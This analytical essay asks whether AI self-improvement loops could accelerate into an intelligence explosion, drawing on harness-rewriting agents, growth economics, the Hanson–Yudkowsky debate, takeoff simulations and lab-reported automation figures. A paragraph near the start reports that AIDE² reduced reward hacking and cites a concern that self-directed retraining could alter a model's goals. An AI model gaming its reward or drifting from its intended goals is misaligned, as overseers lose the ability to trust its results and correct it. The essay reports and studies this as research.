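The Darwin Gödel Machine, AIDE², SelfSearch, Dream-RSI and Organon all left the weights of their language models unchanged. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training programs, but leave this for future work because training a model takes a lot of computation. The experiments therefore measure how much more a system can get out of a given model. They don't show whether an agent with a better harness could train a better model, or whether that model would then design a better harness.

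A fixed model also limits what the system can propose. Rewriting the prompts changes which ideas the model is likely to suggest, but the model gains no new knowledge from training. AIDE² mostly tried variations on published methods, and its later rewrites helped less than its early ones. The fixed model may have limited further progress, or the harness may have had little left to improve. Replacing the model partway through a run would help distinguish these explanations.

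It is also unclear how harness gains combine with better models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had a larger lead over the starting agent when Zhang and colleagues moved it to a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, against 19.0 per cent for the starting agent. But on MLE-Bench, Claude Fable 5 did about equally well in the first and last AIDE² agents. If harnesses help stronger models less, improvements to the two will partly overlap instead of multiplying.

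Testing would also be harder. AIDE² could propose and grade a new version about every two hours. If each version required a month of training, trying 99 one after another would take more than eight years. A system could test its ideas on small models first, but it would then need to know which results hold for large ones.

Retraining could also change the model's goals, which is the risk Salib describes. AIDE² reduced reward hacking by changing the instructions and procedures around a model whose learned goals stayed the same. That gives little evidence about how a model's goals would change if the system rewrote the model's training.

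## What each kind of search implies for the speed of self-improvement

Experiments on systems that rewrite their own harnesses have covered only a few successful rounds of improvement. Whether a longer series would speed up depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last and how much better the system has become at finding it.

### Research as random draws

Economists have a model of research that works like blind search. In 1997 Samuel Kortum treated each new idea as a random draw from a fixed distribution of productivity, and assumed that the economy uses only the best idea so far. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, extends the model. (This is the economist Charles Jones, not the author of the Hex experiments.)

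As with best-of-n, the chance that the next draw beats the best of K earlier draws is about 1/K, so each doubling of the number of draws produces about 0.7 new records on average. The size of those records depends on the upper tail of the distribution.

| Upper tail | Best of K draws grows roughly as | Draws needed for steady percentage growth |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | K^(1/α) | growing exponentially |
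| Lognormal | e^√(2 ln K) | growing faster than exponentially |
| Exponential | ln K | ln K itself growing exponentially |
| Normal | √(2 ln K) | ln K itself growing exponentially |

With a Pareto tail, productivity's growth rate is the growth rate of draws divided by α. If α is 2 and the number of draws rises by 4 per cent a year, productivity rises by about 2 per cent. With an exponential tail, the same growth in draws adds a fixed amount to productivity each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Raising the best score from 10 to 20 takes an increase from about 22,000 draws to 485 million, and doubling it again to 40 takes more than 10¹⁷ draws.

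Kortum concluded that steady growth requires a Pareto tail. Jones shows that thinner tails are enough if ideas are combinations of earlier ideas, as Gutenberg's press combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. N ingredients can make 2^N possible recipes, so if N grows exponentially, the number of recipes grows fast enough for steady growth even with a normal distribution.

In Jones's model, however, researchers who add an ingredient learn the value of every recipe it makes possible. With 100 ingredients already in use, the next one adds about 10³⁰ recipes. Nobody could test them one at a time, so a real economy could grow this way only if a few tests revealed a great deal about the untested recipes. Using test results in this way is directed search, although the recipes in the model are random draws. In 1998 Weitzman, who devised the rule for opening boxes, built a growth model based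 on combinations and found that growth was limited by people's capacity to process ideas, not by the supply of combinations.

Jones finds some support for thin tails in patents and publications. Kortum's version predicts a constant flow of valuable new ideas even as the number of researchers grows, whereas the version with combinations predicts a rising flow. Counts of patents and publications have risen substantially, which fits the version with combinations, but people may also have become more inclined to patent and publish.

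### Ideas that are harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues, measured research productivity in several industries and found it falling. The best-known example is computer chips, whose density doubled about every two years for decades. By the 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Whether this is evidence against an intelligence explosion depends on how fast the results grew compared with the effort. Over those four decades, research effort doubled about four times, while chip density doubled about 21 times. If chips had done the chip research, and doubling their density had doubled the research effort, that effort would have grown more than fast enough to offset the rising difficulty.

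Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional model as a comparison of how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research inputs behind them have grown. If algorithms have improved faster, progress should keep accelerating once better algorithms themselves increase those inputs.

The test also shows what blind search would need. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let A be the efficiency of their algorithms, so that the number of draws per day is proportional to A. If efficiency has a Pareto tail, the best of K draws is about K^(1/α), and the pace of improvement works out as

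dA/dt ∝ A^(2 − α).

Growth accelerates only if the exponent is above 1, which requires α below 1. A distribution with a tail that heavy has an infinite average, and a few extraordinary finds would account for nearly all progress. If α is 2, efficiency rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls toward zero.

With an exponential tail, raising efficiency from 20 to 21 takes about 11,000 times as long as raising it from 10 to 11, even though the system makes nearly twice as many draws per day. Using the gains from blind search to do more blind search therefore leads to an explosion only if enormously valuable ideas are fairly common.

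### When each advance improves the guesses

In these calculations, the system makes more guesses but not better ones. Suppose instead that each advance also shifts the proposal distribution towards good candidates. Let D be the factor by which each improvement raises the number of blind tries that the next one would need. Let G be the factor by which it raises the chance that a guided try succeeds, relative to a blind one, and S the factor by which it raises the number of tries per day. The time needed for each improvement is then

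D ÷ (G × S)

times the time needed for the one before. Progress speeds up if G × S is greater than D.

Suppose the first improvement takes 100 days, and each improvement makes the next 50 per cent harder but allows 10 per cent more tries per day. If each also makes guesses 20 per cent better, the tenth improvement takes 316 days, but if each makes them 50 per cent better, it takes 42. In the second case, the formula implies infinitely many improvements within 1,100 days, so something it leaves out, such as the time an experiment takes, would have to set a limit.

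For some distributions, such as the normal, D grows with each step. A candidate at least five standard deviations above the mean is 110 times as rare as one at least four above. Six is 290 times as rare as five, and seven is 770 times as rare as six. A constant improvement in the chance of success would eventually fail to keep up with this growth.

Guidance can stop improvements from becoming much harder to find if it raises the whole distribution of proposals as the best design improves. Suppose a system's best design starts four standard deviations above its average proposal, and each round raises the best by one standard deviation. If the average stays the same, beating the best design after five rounds takes about 280 trillion times as many tries as at the start. If the average rises by 0.8 standard deviations per round, it takes about 110 times as many. If the average rises as fast as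 the best, the number of tries stays the same.

AlphaZero's training comes close to the last case for a while, because the network learns to propose the moves its search finds. In AI research, nobody knows how much each advance improves the next set of proposals. A discovery about one training method may not help find the next discovery, and reinforcement learning can make a model's proposals narrower. AIDE² tested whether an improved agent was also better at making improvements, but the results were too noisy to tell.

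### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this feedback on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection produced better brains without becoming a better designer, and that people have improved their tools and methods but not the brains that invent them. An AI system that improved its own thinking would also get better at finding further improvements. He expected its insights to compound, perhaps fast enough for one system to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

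Hanson answered that most progress comes from a great many small improvements, which many people find and share, so a single team could pull ahead only by outpacing everyone else at thousands of separate tasks. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose group built computer tools in the 1960s, including the mouse, partly to help it build better ones. The tools were far ahead of their time, but the group did not pull away from its competitors. Yudkowsky replied that the group had sped up only a small part of its work, while unchanged human brains still did most of the thinking.

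In terms of the formula, Engelbart's tools raised G and S too little to offset D. Feedback of this kind is common. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better chips, which power better tools for designing chips. Such loops can continue for decades without producing runaway improvement, so the existence of a loop is not enough to predict it.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated the issue as the question of how much further a mind improves when it reinvests its gains in its own thinking. His main evidence was human evolution, in which brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, apparently without each increase needing far more selection than the last. He also distinguished adding more brains from building better ones. If that distinction holds, the falling productivity of scientists as their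 numbers grow is weak evidence about a system whose individual researchers improve.

The distinction is sound, but the evolutionary evidence covers one lineage, up to human level, and evolution works quite differently from engineering. The evidence suggests that better brains weren't prohibitively hard to find up to that level, but it is little evidence of how hard they are to find beyond it.

Hanson's point about small improvements is also compatible with acceleration. A thousand improvements that each raise efficiency by 1 per cent would multiply it by about 21,000, and each could speed up the search for the next. If laboratories share these improvements, progress could accelerate without any single system getting far ahead. The size of the improvements therefore affects who benefits from an acceleration more than whether one happens.

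### A landscape that decides the result

niplav (2020), in *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, turns the argument for compounding into a simulation. Each point on a grid stands for an algorithm, and its height is that algorithm's intelligence. At every step the program moves to the best adjacent point if that is an improvement. It then checks every point in a surrounding block and moves to the highest. The number of points in the block grows roughly with the square of the program's intelligence, so a better algorithm searches further. The program also gains 0.1 per cent more resources per step, which counts towards its intelligence.

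niplav ran the simulation once on each of 14 landscapes, for 2,048 steps. In nine runs, intelligence jumped at least once after the first step, and one jump made the program about 16 times as intelligent. Growth in resources explains some of the timing. Over a full run, resources alone multiply intelligence by 7.7 and the size of the block by about 60. A program can sit on one peak for a long time until its block grows large enough to include a higher one.

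The program searches every point in each block, so the size of the landscape matters a great deal. At an intelligence of 250, the block on a one-dimensional grid extends 62,500 points in each direction. That covers all or nearly all of the four smallest one-dimensional grids, and none of the runs on those grids had a later jump. In another run, the program reached a height of 246 by the fourth step and stayed there while only its resources grew.

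The heights came from an algorithm designed to draw realistic mountains, in which neighbouring points have similar heights and good points are common. On a single smooth hill, the same program would climb without waiting for a distant peak to come within reach. On a flat plain with a few isolated peaks, it might find nothing for thousands of steps and then make an enormous jump, or it might never move at all. niplav suspects that real algorithms are closer to the flat plain, where most have no intelligence and a very few have a great deal, but labels the post's confidence "highly unlikely".

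The simulation shows that a search that widens as it succeeds can progress in jumps. It doesn't show how often this would happen in AI research, because that depends on a landscape nobody has mapped. The simulated program also gets better only at checking more candidates, not at choosing which ones to check. A system that learned where peaks tend to be could cross the plain without searching all of it.

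### Measuring the loop

The economic models of 2026 are meant to measure the strength of the feedback directly, without describing the landscape. Cunningham and colleagues divide the feedback loop into links: more efficient algorithms produce more capable models, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort produces more efficient algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output caused by a 1 per cent change in its input. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, adjusted for rising difficulty. A strength above 1 meets their test for self-sustaining acceleration.

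The estimates for the first and last links come from published data. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so a tripling of effort has gone with a tripling of efficiency. The loop would therefore sustain itself only if tripling efficiency also tripled effort. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so each point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

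The only evidence on the middle link is self-reported. Staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Claude models had improved by about 16 points since early 2025, when the productivity gain was not clearly above zero, so a fourfold gain works out at 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, which would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

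At 9 per cent per point, the loop still has a considerable strength of about 0.56. A permanent 10 per cent rise in research effort from outside would eventually raise efficiency by about 24 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without help from AI.

The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The figure of three times a year is for pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times a year for the whole process. With that estimate, the threshold in their formula falls to about 7 per cent per point, and the loop would already be self-sustaining if staff really were four times as productive. If they were only twice as productive, each point would add about 4 per cent, and the loop would fall short on either estimate.

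Other evidence points in both directions. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than people assumed, each unit of effort achieves less, which raises the threshold. But the figure for productivity gain per point is an average over a period in which coding agents went from barely useful to doing much of the work, so the gain has probably been rising too.

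### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same threshold in a form that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χ × a ÷ σ.

Here a is the increase in research productivity that a small gain in capability could produce, χ is the share of that increase that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could raise research productivity by 3 per cent, half of that increase survives, and further progress becomes 2 per cent harder. R is then 0.75, so the effects of the gain fade over successive rounds. If four-fifths survived, R would be 1.2 and the effects would grow.

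The amount of ordinary research effort does not appear in the formula. Doubling a laboratory's chips or staff makes everything happen sooner, including the rise in difficulty, so it can produce rapid progress without moving R past 1. Better guidance raises R if each gain in capability improves the choice of the next experiments. In the models, this is the clearest difference between searching more broadly and searching better. Burtsev adds that extra computing power can also raise R, for example if it lets more of the useful results survive testing.

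R also doesn't measure speed. If an improvement takes six months to reach the system that does the research, a loop with an R of 1.5 can at best double the effect of a gain about every ten months, however many experiments run in parallel. With a one-month delay, the same loop could double it in about seven weeks. Because harness changes reach that system much sooner than new models do, a loop that improves harnesses could be faster even if its R were lower.

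In one of Burtsev's simulations, R stays below the threshold of 1 throughout, yet AI feedback cuts the time to reach a distant level of capability from 96 years to 74. In the strongest case, the time between two levels falls from 72 years to less than six months before rising difficulty ends the acceleration. Burtsev chose the settings for these simulations to illustrate the mechanism, and no measurement supports them.

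The model also covers laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each shares enough to add 0.4 to the other's R. Together they have an R of 1.1. This is close to Hanson's picture of many people sharing small improvements, except that progress accelerates.

### Money, chips and growth spurts

Better AI can also earn money, which pays for more chips, data and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with the technological loops between areas of research. Growth becomes explosive if all these loops together overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if none would do so alone.

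In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, which in this literature means the point at which the equations give infinite growth. Halperin also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and the two results are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the work, whereas the simulation shows what would follow if software research no longer needed them. Neither result shows how soon AI could take over the parts of research that people still do.

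The economic loop is likely to be slower than the software loop, since chip factories and power stations take years to build. It also depends on people being willing to have them built. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

A self-improvement loop can also be strong for a time and then stall. Suppose training spends half of its computation on each of two processes, and AI agents can speed up only one of them. If they make that process ten times as efficient, training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient overall, and further progress on that process can never make training more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making existing programs run faster. The research agents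 also did best on tasks of this kind, so an early acceleration might come from a narrow set of improvements and end when those ran out.

A test by METR in July 2026 shows how quickly returns can diminish. Agents tried to speed up nanoGPT training with increasing computing budgets. They found the first gains cheaply, but spending beyond the low thousands of dollars per run achieved little more. Human contributors put the cost of their own labour at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent speed-up, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' returns curve comes from a single run, and newer models have since kept finding improvements for longer. Still, the pattern looks like a search that has used up the ideas it can readily propose.

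### Experiments and research taste

Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but those researchers also need chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If chips for experiments are scarce, thousands of extra agents may mostly add to the number of experiments waiting to run.

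Suppose a laboratory can run 100 large experiments a month and 2 per cent of its ideas work. If it chooses ideas at random, it finds two improvements a month. With ten times as many agents, it could generate ten times as many ideas but would still find only two improvements. If the agents learned to choose well enough for 10 per cent of experiments to succeed, they would find ten, as many as random choice would find with 500 experiments. A laboratory gains more from choosing well when it can run fewer experiments for each idea.

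Researchers call the ability to get more value from each experiment research taste. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes taste as a separate term in its model of AI progress, which multiplies the rate of experiments by the value a laboratory gets from each one. Improving taste can therefore keep the self-improvement loop going on fixed hardware, while making agents write code faster matters less and less once experiments become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues list taste as a future addition to their own model.

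The gains from better taste are also limited. In the example, taste could raise the success rate at most fifty-fold, because every experiment would then succeed. Further progress would need more valuable ideas. Agents also have to learn taste from the results of experiments, so scarce computing power slows how fast they learn it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a related objection to models that simply count researchers. It argues that they implausibly imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher. The paper therefore separates efficiency, the output per unit of computing on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. More efficient agents can try more of the ideas within their reach, but only more capable agents can take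 on tasks that current agents would fail however many times they tried.

There is also evidence that past algorithmic progress depended on larger training runs. Many improvements help big models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more training computation than is available, so progress on a fixed stock of chips stops.

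Laboratories may have found improvements that depend on more chips because they were looking for them. They expected to have more chips each year, so they had little reason to search for methods that work best on a fixed supply. A system short of chips could search for such methods instead. If many exist, a chip shortage would slow self-improvement less than the historical record suggests.

### What the laboratories report

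Most available figures measure how much AI systems do, not how well they search. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research in August 2026. If that share reflects the time the work would otherwise take people, handing that work over completely would let the same staff do at most 1.35 times as much. Claude also speeds up work that people lead, so the total effect could be larger. Anthropic also says engineers' output, measured in lines of code, rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code does not necessarily lead to more discoveries.

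In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, people estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff. Both figures are self-reported. Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress, but METR's later study put the company's pace on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. A narrow acceleration would appear first on such tasks.

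Anthropic's comparison of Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers comes closer to measuring taste. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. If the quality of decisions is normally distributed and varies equally for the model and the researchers, Mythos Preview leads by about half a standard deviation. That is a meaningful improvement in a few months, but the company made the comparison itself, and picking the better of two next steps is easier than choosing a direction for months of work.

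*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much computing goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much AI's ideas contribute to better models. It also found no publicly known system that sets its own research agenda.

A laboratory could use its own records to count how many experiments of a given size it runs for each improvement of a given value, and compare that number across successive models. If the number falls when a new model starts choosing the experiments, and the old model doesn't do equally well on the same problems, the choice of experiments is improving faster than the problems are getting harder. If the number rises while total progress speeds up, the laboratory is moving faster mainly because it is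 running more experiments.
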